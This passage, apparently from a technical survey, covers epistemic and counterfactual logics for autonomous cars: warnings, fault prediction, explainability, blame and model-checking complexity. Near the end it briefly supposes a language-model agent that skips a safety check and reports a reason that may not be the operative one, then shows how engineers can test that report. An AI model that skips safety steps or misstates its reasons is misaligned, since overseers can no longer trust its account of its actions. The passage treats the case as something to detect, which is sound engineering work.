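Logics of agency make the same distinction between stages. They are often called stit logics, for "seeing to it that", and [a]φ means that agent a sees to it that φ by its current choice. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, uses terms from game theory for what an agent knows at each stage:

| Stage | What the agent can know | Far car with the better sensor, person in the left lane |
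|---|---|---|
| *ex ante*, before choosing | what will be true whatever anyone chooses | there is a person in the left lane |
| *ex interim*, having chosen | what its own choice ensures, whatever the others choose | keeping left will hit them |
| *ex post*, after everyone has acted | what everyone's choices together ensured | the driver did not brake either |

*Ex ante*, the car does not know that it will hit the person, because it can still brake. *Ex post*, it is too late to avoid the collision. A warning has to come at the stage between these two. Ramírez Abarca's formula for this stage is K_a[a]X φ, which means that agent a knows that its choice ensures φ at the next moment. This is essentially F φ with knowledge in place of cognition, and it resembles Herzig and Troquard's operator Kstit. The formula is related to know-how in the same way that F φ is related to A φ.

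Ramírez Abarca illustrates the middle stage with a bomb squad. Luther has to cut one of two wires without knowing which detonators his colleague Ethan has dealt with. He cuts the red one because it is the better bet, and the bomb explodes. In another version, Luther has found out what Ethan did, but he cuts the red wire anyway because he is secretly working for the terrorists. His action and its result are the same in both versions, but in the second he knows that his choice will set off the bomb.

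In Ramírez Abarca's logic, an agent may also be unsure which action it has chosen. For instance, Ethan might disarm one of two detonators that he cannot tell apart. F assumes that agents know their own actions, so a modeller should again describe a car's actions as commands, such as "apply the brakes", rather than as physical effects.

### Three triggers for a warning

An engineer could connect an alarm to any of these conditions:

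- F(hit): the car foresees that its action will hit someone.
- ¬F(no hit): the car does not foresee that its action will avoid a hit.
- K¬H(no hit): the car knows that it has no know-how to avoid a hit.

The next table compares them in the original crossing example, where the sensor does not show the person's lane. The car's cognition allows every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose a driver who hears the alarm while the car is far away has time to take over and brake, but one who first hears it when the car is near has no time to act.

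| Distance and reading | Action | F(hit) | ¬F(no hit) | K¬H(no hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far or near, nothing ahead | any | silent | silent | silent |
| far, something ahead or fog | brake | silent | silent | silent |
| far, something ahead or fog | keep left or right | silent | alarm | silent |
| near, something ahead | brake | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| near, something ahead | keep left or right | silent | alarm | alarm |
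| near, fog | any | silent | alarm | alarm |

F(hit) triggers the alarm only when the car is near the person and will hit them even though it brakes, which is too late. With a better sensor, F(hit) would become true earlier if the car stayed in a lane where it saw a person far ahead. But no sensible planner would stay in that lane. If a planner avoids every action that it foresees will hit someone, unless it has no alternative, F(hit) becomes true only when every action would hit someone. An alarm based on F(hit) is therefore mainly useful for catching faults in the planner.

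A warning triggered by K¬H(no hit) also comes too late. A car that is still far away always knows how to avoid a hit, so the alarm stays off even if the car is not braking. The trigger does not depend on what the car is doing. It would suit a car that always uses its know-how, but a driver needs the warning most when the car has a safe option and is not taking it.

Only ¬F(no hit) warns the driver in time, but it also gives false alarms. If a far car keeps left, the alarm sounds in five situations: L and R in clear weather, and E, L and R in fog. The car hits someone in only two of them. In fog the alarm sounds before there is any sign of a person, which may be too early to be useful. On a real road, somebody could nearly always step out, so the alarm would hardly ever stop and drivers would learn to ignore it.

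Designers can reduce false alarms by limiting the situations that the car has to allow for, as with know-how, or by giving the driver more information. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that give one of three verdicts about a requirement: it will hold, it will not hold, or the observations so far do not determine which. A car could similarly distinguish F(no hit), F(hit) and the case where neither is true. In the third case it might display "road not visible" and sound the loud alarm only when it has detected something.

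The model so far leaves out the driver. Once the driver is included as an agent, F(hit) means that the car's action leads to a hit *whatever the driver does*. F(hit) is therefore false while the driver can still prevent the hit by braking, and once it is true, a warning is useless. The other trigger, ¬F(no hit), can set off a warning even when the car is braking safely, because the driver might take over and steer into someone. Both triggers should therefore be conditional on the driver doing nothing. F(driver does nothing → hit) can be true while the driver still has time to prevent the hit.

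### When an agent has a duty to warn

A warning is useful only if its recipient can do something about the danger. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines an operator, written W here because B stands for belief. W(C, D) φ is true if φ happened and group C knew how group D could have prevented it. C knew how if the same action by D would have prevented φ in every situation that C could not distinguish from the actual one.

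Their example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969 by Prosenjit Poddar, a fellow student at the University of California. Less than two months earlier, Poddar had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill her, and the psychiatrist reported this to the campus police. Naumov and Tao simplify the case to a game in which the attack could come in October or November and Tarasoff's parents can take her away for one of those months. The parents had a way to save her, but they did not know which month to choose. The university did know, so W(university, parents)(Tarasoff is killed) is true. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists in such cases must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include warning the victim.

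The definition also applies to the far car that detects a person, keeps left and hits them. The driver could have braked, and braking works in both L and R, so the car knew how the driver could have prevented the hit. By one of Naumov and Tao's axioms, if W(C, D) φ is true, then C knew beforehand that W(C, D) φ would be true if φ happened. An engineer can therefore make the car warn the driver if it may hit someone and knows how the driver could prevent that.

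But that trigger misses some useful warnings. Suppose the car is near and reads "something ahead", and this time the driver has just enough time to steer. The car can't tell which lane the person is in, but a driver looking at a phone could look up, see the person and steer around them. No single action by the driver works in both L and R, so the car doesn't know how the driver could prevent the hit, and W(car, driver)(hit) is false. The car can still give a useful warning if it knows that the driver *would know how* to avoid the hit after looking up, even if it doesn't know which way the driver should steer.

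The formula also differs from the court's ruling, under which the duty arises when a therapist "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" that a patient is dangerous. W covers only what an agent knew, so a manufacturer could make W false by fitting a worse sensor, although most people would say that the car should have known. W(car, driver)(hit) means that the car had a duty to warn the driver, so it remains true even if the car gave a warning and the driver ignored it. An investigator who wants to know whether the car neglected that duty also has to check whether it gave a warning.

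### Predictable faults

Control engineers have studied a similar question for machines that run a fixed program. They ask whether an observer who sees only some of the machine's events can always predict a fault before it happens. Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, call a fault with this property predictable. By their definition, as Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, restate it, there must be a moment before each fault at which the observations show that the fault is bound to happen within some fixed number of steps. In the notation used for diagnosability, and assuming perfect recall, the requirement is roughly

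□(X fault → K(O fault ∨ ◇ fault)).

The observer must know, one step before the fault, that the fault has occurred or will occur. Replacing X with X^d requires this knowledge d steps before the fault. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) likewise requires an observer to predict every fault k steps before it occurs.

Suppose a car's program keeps left whenever its sensor reads "something ahead", and the fault is hitting a person. The original sensor gives the same reading in L, where the car hits the person, and in R, where it does not, so the hit is not predictable. It becomes predictable with a sensor that shows which lane the person is in.

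Jéron, Marchand and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, give an algorithm that searches for pairs of runs like this one. The two runs have the same observations, but one is at the last moment for a prediction while the other can still avoid the fault forever. If no such pair exists, the fault is predictable. The search takes time polynomial in the number of states. They also prove that every predictable fault is diagnosable. The converse is false, since a tyre that bursts without warning is easy to diagnose but impossible to predict.

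A prediction one step ahead may not give an operator enough time, so Cassez and Grastien add a minimum warning time. In their example, a machine can take one of two paths, and only one leads to a fault. An observer who sees only the order of events can predict the fault only when it is the next event. On the harmless path, a certain event always happens within the first two time units. If an observer with a clock has not seen that event by then, the fault is inevitable. It cannot occur before time 5, so the observer has three time units of warning. Clocks also make it harder to check whether faults can be predicted early enough. Cassez and Grastien prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for systems with clocks, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the model.

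Slow communication can use up the warning time. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) points out that when observations arrive late, the observer may learn of an event that preceded the fault only after the fault has occurred. Because the standard definition of predictability does not handle such delays well, the paper redefines it to require that the observer be certain of the fault before it occurs, despite the delay. A roadside camera that warns cars over a radio link needs this stricter definition.

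Predictability also raises the same difficulty about the driver as F(hit) does. A fault is predictable only if the observer can know that it is inevitable, and it isn't inevitable if an operator can still prevent it. Jéron and colleagues want predictions so that an operator can halt or reconfigure the system in time. The model therefore has to leave out the operator's response and describe what will happen if nobody intervenes. If the model includes emergency braking, a collision may never be predictable until it is too late to brake.

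Prediction is harder when engineers are still designing the controller. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* that what happens next depends on control decisions nobody has made yet. Their algorithm assumes which states the system can reach later, uses those assumptions to make predictions, and then permits only control decisions consistent with them. They prove that it finds a suitable controller whenever one exists. This works because the engineer decides what the controller will do. A driver's behavior can't be fixed in advance this way, so a car's warnings have to rely on an estimate of how quickly the driver will respond.

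## Explaining past behaviour

A driver may get a warning too late, or ignore it, and afterwards people will want to know why the car drove on. The car's log can usually be used to establish that it drove on, because it contains the command "keep left", but the reason is harder to establish. The log would contain the same command whether the planner classified the sensor's reading as a plastic bag and ignored it, or never received the reading.

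### Why A does not mean "can explain"

Tao and Zhang want one operator to cover both prediction and explanation, so they also read A φ as "the agent can explain φ". A φ requires an action that leads to φ in every situation the agent's cognition allows. Developers could use this reading to investigate a crash like the one involving the school bus. Suppose the car can explain why it detected no stop sign while its detection feature was on, and knows that it keeps driving in those circumstances. It can then explain why it kept driving, and the developers learn that it may not recognise stop signs on school buses.

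The definition of A doesn't support this reading, because K φ implies A φ in all their games. If the agent knows φ, then φ is true in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one, whatever it does there. Cognition allows only these situations, so any action satisfies the definition of A φ. If A meant "can explain", an agent could explain everything it knows. But in clear weather the car at the crossing knows that there is a person ahead and doesn't know why the person is standing in the road.

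The reading also fails for the car's own actions. A(keeps driving) is true whenever "keep driving" is among the car's actions, so a car that braked could "explain" why it drove on. Replacing A with the foresight operator F fixes this, but K φ implies F φ by the same argument as before. An explanation has to show what φ depended on, and neither operator compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

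### What would have happened otherwise

Finkbeiner and Siber build this comparison into the logic they propose in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*. They combine linear temporal logic and K with the counterfactual conditionals that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1973. Their formulas consist of basic facts, ¬, ∧, K_a, the temporal operators X ("next") and U ("until") with their past counterparts Y ("one step ago") and S ("since"), and two counterfactual operators:

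- φ □→_a ψ: if φ had been true, ψ would have been true.
- φ ◇→_a ψ: if φ had been true, ψ might have been true. This is short for ¬(φ □→_a ¬ψ).

To evaluate "if the car had braked, it would not have hit anyone", we look at runs in which the car brakes at that moment and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual run. In Finkbeiner and Siber's main example, one run is at least as close to the actual run as another if every change to the agents' choices in the first is also in the second. The subscript on the arrow lets each agent have its own measure of closeness. The model must contain runs in which the car brakes, even if its program would never have braked there.

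Sometimes no run in which φ is true is closest, because there is always a closer one. Lewis's rule for "would" therefore requires only one run in which φ and ψ are both true, provided ψ is also true in every run at least as close in which φ is true. The conditional is also true if φ is true in no run that counts as possible. This rule gives odd results when two runs differ from the actual one in unrelated ways. Suppose the car kept left. The run in which it brakes and the run in which it keeps right involve different changes, so neither is at least as close as the other. By Lewis's rule, "if the car had braked or kept right, it would have braked" is true, because the run in which it brakes satisfies the rule. Finkbeiner and Siber add a stricter "would" that takes both alternatives into account and makes the sentence false.

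Their example is a hiring system. In each round a recruiter decides on a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and at the same moment an applicant applies with a job and a gender. There is an offer if both match. The main requirement is

□(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer)),

where ⋁ means "or" over all pairs α, β of the applicant's possible attributes. Whenever there is no offer, there must be a particular pair with which the applicant knows they might have got one.

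Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If applicants see the recruiter's preferences after each decision, she knows that she might have got an offer by applying for sales. If the preferences stay hidden, then for all she knows the recruiter wanted someone for accounting, and the requirement fails. Her abilities are the same in both systems. She can't ensure that she gets an offer in either, because even when applicants see the preferences, they see them only after applying.

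Finkbeiner and Siber distinguish four kinds of explainability for a whole system:

| Kind | What must be true after every rejection |
|---|---|
| Internal | The applicant knows which attributes of their own might have led to an offer |
| Weak | The applicant knows only that some attributes of their own might have |
| General | The applicant knows an explanation, which may involve the recruiter's preferences |
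| External | The recruiter knows which of the applicant's attributes might have led to an offer |

If an applicant cannot qualify for accounting and the recruiter wants an accountant, internal explainability fails but general explainability can still hold. The designer can also exclude changes that are of no use to the applicant. If the applicant's measure of closeness rules out runs in which they have a different gender, a rejection because of gender has no internal explanation, although the recruiter may know what caused it.

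The formula for weak explainability needs a correction. Finkbeiner and Siber write K_a((⋁(α ∧ β)) ◇→_a offer), with the disjunction inside the counterfactual. One of the pairs always describes the actual application, so the closest run that satisfies the disjunction is the actual run, in which the applicant got no offer. The formula is therefore false after every rejection. Moving the disjunction outside the counterfactual gives K_a ⋁((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer), which has the intended meaning. Internal explainability then implies weak explainability, as they say it should.

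The two kinds differ at the crossing when the car is near in clear weather and a person is in the left lane. We assume that the possible causes are the car's three commands and that the impact doesn't show which lane the person was in.

| Command | What the car knows after the hit | Internal | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep left | The person was in the left lane, so keeping right would have avoided them | true | true |
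| brake | The person was in one of the lanes, so one of the other commands would have avoided them | false | true |

A car can be fully explainable and still unsafe. The car that kept left did not know how to avoid the person before it hit them. Afterwards it can explain the collision, because the impact revealed where the person was.

"Might" and "would" are equivalent here because nothing happens by chance. On a real road, braking *might* have prevented almost any collision, so a safety engineer should use the stricter "would".

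### Comparing runs

An engineer can check "never hit anyone" by examining each run separately, but checking explainability requires comparing runs. Evaluating the knowledge operator K involves comparing the actual run with those that gave the agent the same observations, and evaluating the counterfactual involves comparing each of these with runs in which something was different. Computer scientists call a property that depends on several runs together a hyperproperty. Secrecy is another example, since a password is secret only if the same observations could have occurred with a different password.

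Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide, for any finite model and any formula of their logic, whether the model satisfies the formula. They translate the formula into a first-order logic whose variables stand for moments in runs. This logic can express that one moment comes before another in the same run and that moments in two runs occur at the same time. Researchers already had an algorithm for checking such formulas. In the worst case, the computation required grows as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the formula nests K's and counterfactuals. Formulas with only K and time can already require this much computation, but the explainability requirements contain little nesting.

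The hiring formula lists every possible explanation in advance. Engineers cannot always write such a list, because a cause may reach back any number of steps. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, therefore replace the list with a quantifier:

□(ψ → ∃Z K_a(Z causes ψ)).

Here Z is a property of the actions in a run, and it specifies which of them would have to change for ψ not to happen. Logics that quantify freely over sets of runs are undecidable. This logic has a decidable part that covers the explainability requirements, because ψ has exactly one cause in this sense at each moment of each run. The algorithm only has to check that the cause is the same in all the runs the agent cannot tell apart.

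### Knowing why, and telling someone who does not

Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, impose the same requirement without specifying what counts as an explanation. They write Ky φ for "the agent knows why φ". It is true if the agent knows φ and a single explanation accounts for φ in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The order of the quantifiers matters, as it did for know-how, because an agent may know that φ has some explanation without knowing which explanation is right.

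Knowing why φ (Ky φ) implies knowing that φ (K φ), but not the reverse. Someone can know that Fermat's last theorem is true, and even know that Andrew Wiles knows why, without knowing why themselves. Knowing why φ and knowing why ψ also doesn't imply knowing why both are true. Xu and colleagues give the example of physicists, who have quantum mechanics for the very small and general relativity for the very large, but no theory that covers both.

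One of their laws is that an agent that knows why φ → ψ and why φ also knows why ψ. They admit that this is doubtful for causal explanations. I may know why a flagpole's shadow has a certain length, and why a shadow of that length implies a pole of a certain height, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

The modeller has to supply the explanations and specify where each one applies, which makes the logic flexible but easy to abuse. If an engineer lists "the software decided to" as the only explanation and applies it everywhere, the car counts as knowing why it did everything it knows it did.

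Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to what the hearer already knows. Suppose a man who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing gets lung cancer. His job explains the cancer to someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer but doesn't know where he worked. If the hearer already knows about his job, the explanation is the link between asbestos and cancer.

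Their models consist of variables connected by equations, and a context sets the values that come from outside the model. The hearer's knowledge is the set of contexts the hearer considers possible. A fact E explains φ to that hearer if:

- φ is true in all of those contexts.
- E is a sufficient cause of φ in each of those contexts in which E is true.
- no part of E meets the previous condition alone.
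- the hearer considers it possible that E is true and possible that it is false.

Roughly, E is a sufficient cause if changing E would have made φ false, perhaps with some other variables held at suitable values. Holding other variables fixed matters when, for example, two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would burn down the forest. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, but if we hold the second match back, the fire depends on the first, so the first arsonist is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

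Some events have no explanation in this sense. Suppose a television has sound but no picture, and its owner knows that this occasionally happens for mysterious reasons even when the picture tube is fine. A faulty tube is not a full explanation, because the mysterious reason may also be present. The mysterious reason becomes an explanation if the modeller adds a variable for it. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain natural phenomena and to naming clusters of symptoms in medicine. An error code such as "unexpected planner state" could similarly become an explanation for a crash.

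Researchers are still developing the definition of explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker and studies the exchange between speaker and hearer, which is closer to what happens when a manufacturer answers an investigator.

### Three verdicts on one crash

A car is far from the crossing in clear weather. Its sensor reads "something ahead", but the car keeps left and hits a person in the left lane. The program should have braked, and exactly one of two faults occurred. Either the planner classified the reading as a plastic bag, or the reading never reached the planner. The log contains the reading, the command and the impact, but nothing that distinguishes the faults. Does an engineer who has read the log and understands the program know why the car hit the person?

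| Account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finkbeiner and Siber, with the car's commands as possible causes | yes | Whichever fault occurred, braking would have avoided the hit |
| Xu and colleagues, with the two faults as explanations | no | Neither fault accounts for the hit in both situations she considers possible |
| Halpern and Pearl | she still lacks an explanation | She already knows that the car kept left, so this cannot explain the hit to her, but learning which fault occurred would |

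A passenger may know only that the car was far away and hit someone. As far as the passenger knows, the car could have kept right and hit someone in the right lane, so "it kept left" is an explanation for the passenger by Halpern and Pearl's definition.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a possible cause. The engineer could use the faults instead of the commands in the counterfactual formula. She knows that if neither fault had occurred, the car would have braked and hit nobody, so the formula is still true. But "if nothing had gone wrong, there would have been no crash" is an empty explanation that fits almost any crash. Finkbeiner and Siber offer a way to exclude it, which is to require that no part of the condition would have been enough alone:

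K((¬dismissed ∧ ¬lost) ◇→ ¬hit ∧ ¬(¬dismissed ◇→ ¬hit) ∧ ¬(¬lost ◇→ ¬hit)).

This formula is false. Whether the planner dismissed the reading or the reading was lost, removing that fault alone would have prevented the hit. With the faults as causes and this extra condition, the counterfactual account, like the others, implies that the log is inadequate. Engineers who want a car to explain why it drove on should therefore state the requirement in terms of the causes of the command. A log can meet a requirement that uses only the commands themselves and still leave the fault unknown.

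### What the car has to record

All three accounts require the agent's local state to preserve the relevant information. If two pasts with different causes lead to the same local state, an agent in that state doesn't know which cause operated, and no software can determine it from that state alone.

Finkbeiner and Siber assume perfect recall, so their algorithm may find a car explainable when the real car has already overwritten the evidence. Uber's software, for example, discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Their formula also requires an explanation only at the moment of the event. This is enough under perfect recall, because the agent never loses what it has learned about the past. For a real car, engineers should require that the recorder still contain the explanation when an investigator reads it, perhaps weeks later. The K in the requirement should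 represent the investigator's knowledge, and her local state should include the recorder's contents.

Perfect recall does not help the car identify a cause it never observed. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the planner's memory, and a software bug could have produced the same readings and commands, the car cannot determine the cause even from a complete record of those readings and commands.

A small addition to a system can also make it unexplainable. Finkbeiner and colleagues use rock paper scissors as an example. A player who chose rock and learns only that they lost knows that the opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won. Some people play with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. In that version, a player who loses with rock doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won. Similarly, when engineers add a component that can make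 a car drive on, they need to check whether the old log is still sufficient.

Recording everything would avoid many of these problems but could expose private information. Finkbeiner and colleagues study this conflict in a Dutch auction, where the price falls step by step and the first person to bid wins. A losing bidder wants to know which earlier bid would have won. Bidders who see only their own bids cannot always know this. If they see everyone's bids they can, but then no bid is private. If the system instead announces only that the first bid has arrived, losers can work out when they should have bid, and with three or more bidders they don't learn who bid. With two bidders, a loser who hadn't bid knows that the other one did. A car's recorder could similarly store "reading received, dismissed as debris" instead of video of everyone on the street.

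### Blame and the agent that did not look

Finding the cause of a crash does not settle who is to blame. A traditional principle holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argue that this condition is too weak when people lack information. In their example, a self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car. The car's driver can see that the truck isn't slowing down, but she doesn't know its exact speed, so she can't tell whether slowing down or speeding up would save her. She slows down and they collide. She could have avoided the collision by speeding up, but a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio and slowed down anyway would be blameable.

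By their definition, an agent is blameable for φ if φ is true and the agent knew how to prevent it. In the notation used here, this is φ ∧ H ¬φ, with know-how judged before the agent acts. Suppose a car far from the crossing reads "something ahead", keeps left and hits someone. It is blameable because it knew that braking would prevent the hit. A car near the crossing with the same reading is not blameable, whichever command it chose. The agent doesn't have to know that φ happened, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still blameable for the death.

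The definition covers many people whom nobody would blame. It doesn't require the agent to have caused φ or to have had any duty to prevent it. A pedestrian who sees the far car coming and could step out of the road also knows how to prevent the hit, so the pedestrian is blameable. Whenever an agent is blameable, so is every group that contains it. Naumov and Tao defend this treatment of groups with a news headline that blamed millennials for the decline of American cheese, although some millennials presumably eat it.

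Blame is harder to judge when an agent chose not to look. Suppose a near car has a camera that would show which lane the person is in, but its program leaves the camera off to save power. The person is in the left lane, and the car keeps left and hits them. When the car chose its lane, it knew only that someone was in one of the two lanes, so it did not know how to prevent the hit and is not blameable. As with the duty to warn, a manufacturer could keep its cars from being blameable by having them observe less.

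The verdict changes if the investigator considers a slightly earlier moment, when the car could still have switched on the camera. The plan "switch on the camera, then take the free lane" avoids a hit whether the person is on the left or the right. The car knew at that moment how to prevent the hit, so it is blameable. Naumov and Tao's games have only one round, so the modeller has to treat the whole plan as a single action. Investigators who use the definition should also apply it to choices before the last one, including choices about what to observe.

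By the definition, the operator in Tempe knew how to prevent the collision even though she wasn't looking and hadn't seen anyone, because while there was still time to stop, braking would have prevented it in every situation she could not rule out. But the definition also implies that a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van knew how to prevent it. The driver knew that slowing to walking pace would do so, but few people would blame them for not slowing down that much.

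The two drivers differ because one of them should have been looking. Naumov and Tao's earlier paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), notes that the US Model Penal Code distinguishes types of responsibility by what a person knew or should have known. K and H cover only what the person knew. To express "should have known", an engineer or a lawyer has to add a standard for which observations an agent must make.

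### Stated reasons and operative reasons

A recorder stores readings and commands, but some agents can also give their reasons in words. The reasons an agent states may leave out or differ from the operative reason, which is the one its action depended on. This matters especially for agents built on language models, because people often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted.

An engineer can use the counterfactual account to test an agent's explanation of its behaviour. Suppose an agent skips a safety check and reports that it did so because a deadline was close. The engineer can remove the deadline, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent again several times. If it now performs the check, skipping it depended on the deadline. If it still skips the check, the deadline was probably not the reason, although the agent may have had two sufficient reasons, as with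 the two arsonists. To find out, she has to remove the other possible reasons too. Without such tests, she knows the reason from the agent's report only if the reported reason is the true one in every run in which the agent would have given her the same report.

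## Checking these properties on real systems

Rerunning an agent several times shows only what it did on those runs, but a safety requirement covers every possible run. Whether K φ is true also depends on situations that may never come up in a test. Model checking covers all these runs and situations automatically. An engineer supplies a finite model of the system and a formula, and a program called a model checker finds the situations in the model where the formula is true.

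### How a model checker evaluates K and ⟨a⟩

Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard procedure. The checker starts with the smallest parts of the formula and finds the set of situations where each part is true. For a basic fact the model already contains this set. For ¬φ the checker takes every situation outside the set for φ, and for φ ∧ ψ it takes the situations in both sets. Evaluating K φ takes three steps:

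1. Find the situations where φ is false.
2. Add every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from one of these.
3. Remove all of them from the model. K φ is true in the situations that are left.

The crossing example has twelve situations. "There is a person ahead" is false in the four with an empty road (far or near, in clear weather or fog). In clear weather the car can tell an empty road from an occupied one, so step 2 adds nothing. In fog it can't, so step 2 adds the foggy versions of L and R at both distances, bringing the number of situations to remove to eight. K(person ahead) is true in exactly the four that remain, which are L and R in clear weather at both distances.

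To evaluate ⟨a⟩φ, the checker tries each of agent a's actions in every situation and keeps the situations where some action leads to φ whatever the other agents do. In all twelve situations of the example, at least one of the car's actions avoids a hit, so ⟨car⟩¬hit is true everywhere. K⟨car⟩¬hit is also true everywhere, because step 1 finds no situation where ⟨car⟩¬hit is false.

To evaluate the know-how formula H ¬hit, the checker tries each action on a whole group of indistinguishable situations at once. At the crossing, H ¬hit is false only when the car is near and either detects something or is in fog, which matches the result already found by hand.

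For requirements that cover many steps, such as ⟨car⟩□¬hit, the checker removes unsafe situations round by round, as in the example of the two robots and the carriage. Every round except the last removes at least one situation, so the procedure always ends.

### Why partial information makes ability harder to check

This repetition gives wrong answers when agents can follow only uniform strategies. Jamroga and Penczek explain that an agent's choice in one situation then fixes its choice in every situation it cannot distinguish from that one.

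Suppose a car has lost its brakes and is approaching a person on the kerb, who will step into one of the two lanes just before the car arrives. The sensor will read "something ahead" whichever lane the person chooses. Working backwards, the checker finds that keeping right is safe if the person steps left, and keeping left is safe if they step right. Because there is a safe lane in either case, it reports that the car can guarantee avoiding a hit even while the person is still on the kerb. But no program for this car can guarantee that, because the sensor reading is the same in both cases, so the car has to choose the same lane.

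The checker therefore has to examine whole strategies. It picks a uniform strategy, deletes from the model every move that the strategy rules out, and checks whether any remaining run contains a hit. If one does, it tries another strategy. For the car without brakes, "keep left" fails because there is still a run in which the person steps left, and "keep right" fails because there is still one in which they step right.

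There are fewer uniform strategies than strategies of other kinds. In the original crossing example, the car has three actions and six local states, which gives 3⁶ = 729 uniform strategies. If it could act differently in each of the twelve situations, it would have 3¹² = 531,441 strategies. Searching the uniform strategies is still harder in general, because the checker can't build a uniform strategy one situation at a time. A car with 40 local states has about 10¹⁹ uniform strategies, too many to try one by one.

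### What the checks cost

When agents have full information, checking a formula of Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. Doubling the number of transitions at most about doubles the time, so an engineer who can fit the model into memory can usually check it.

When strategies must be uniform and depend only on the current local state, checking a property is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call a subroutine for problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Here the subroutine finds a strategy and the rest of the algorithm checks it. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, so a tool is likely to handle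 some large models quickly and take too long on others of similar size.

If agents have partial information and perfect recall, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. The proof uses two agents who work together but observe different things, and a third who opposes them. Jamroga and Penczek describe how to build a model in which the pair can keep a certain fact true forever exactly when a given program never halts. A checker that always gave the right answer could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A tool may still settle an engineer's particular model, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will finish.

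Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- Only one agent needs the strategy. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.
- The members of the group can communicate without restriction.
- The formula looks only one step ahead. Memory then makes no difference, because only the first action of a strategy matters.
- The strategy may use only a fixed amount of memory. The checker then has a finite number of candidates.

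An engineer can therefore use perfect recall when checking one car, or several cars that share everything they observe. If two cars have to coordinate without sharing their observations, checking is undecidable unless she limits what they remember.

These complexity results assume a model that lists every situation and transition, but engineers usually describe a system with variables and rules instead. Just 30 yes/no variables allow more than a billion situations. Adding agents also increases the number of transitions. If ten cars each choose among three actions, a single situation has up to 59,049 joint actions.

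*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the cost against the length of such a description. Its results for uniform memoryless strategies correct an earlier result that had placed the problem with several steps in a lower complexity class.

| Question about a group of agents | Model lists every situation | Model is a compact description |
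|---|---|---|
| Can they guarantee φ at the next step? | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Do they know how to guarantee φ at the next step? | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ, polynomial for one or two agents | P^NEXP-complete |
| Do they have a strategy for a goal several steps away? | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |

PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. P^NEXP resembles Δ₂ᴾ, except that the solutions the subroutine searches for can be exponentially long. Strategies can be that long because they must prescribe an action for every reading, and 30 observable yes/no variables give about a billion readings. Problems that are complete for P^NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

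The table also suggests that know-how takes more computation to check than ability, even one step ahead. For a single car the difference is small, since the checker only has to try each action on one set of situations. In a larger group, each agent has to choose one action for all the situations it can't tell apart. Agents differ in which situations they can tell apart, so one agent's choice can restrict the choices of all the others.

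Formulas about knowledge of strategies can take even more computation to check. The K used so far leaves out what an agent could infer from its own program. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) includes each agent's strategy in the description of a situation, so that a formula can express what an agent knows once it takes its own strategy into account. Checking is EXPSPACE-complete for the richest version of the logic, so it may need exponential memory, but polynomial memory is enough for some useful fragments.

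### The tools and the sizes they can handle

MCMAS is one of the leading model checkers for systems with several agents. *Logic Column 19* (2007) describes how it works. For each agent, the engineer lists the local states, the actions, the actions allowed in each state and the rules for moving to the next state. The tool computes every situation the system can reach, finds those where the formula is true, and checks whether the initial situation is among them.

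MCMAS can handle large models because it represents a whole set of situations as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions in which identical branches are merged, instead of storing each situation separately. The set of all situations where the left lane is empty may need only one question, however many other variables the model has. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015) wrote in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* that such tools could comfortably verify systems with 10¹⁵ situations and more. The underwater vehicle study also used MCMAS, but on a much smaller model.

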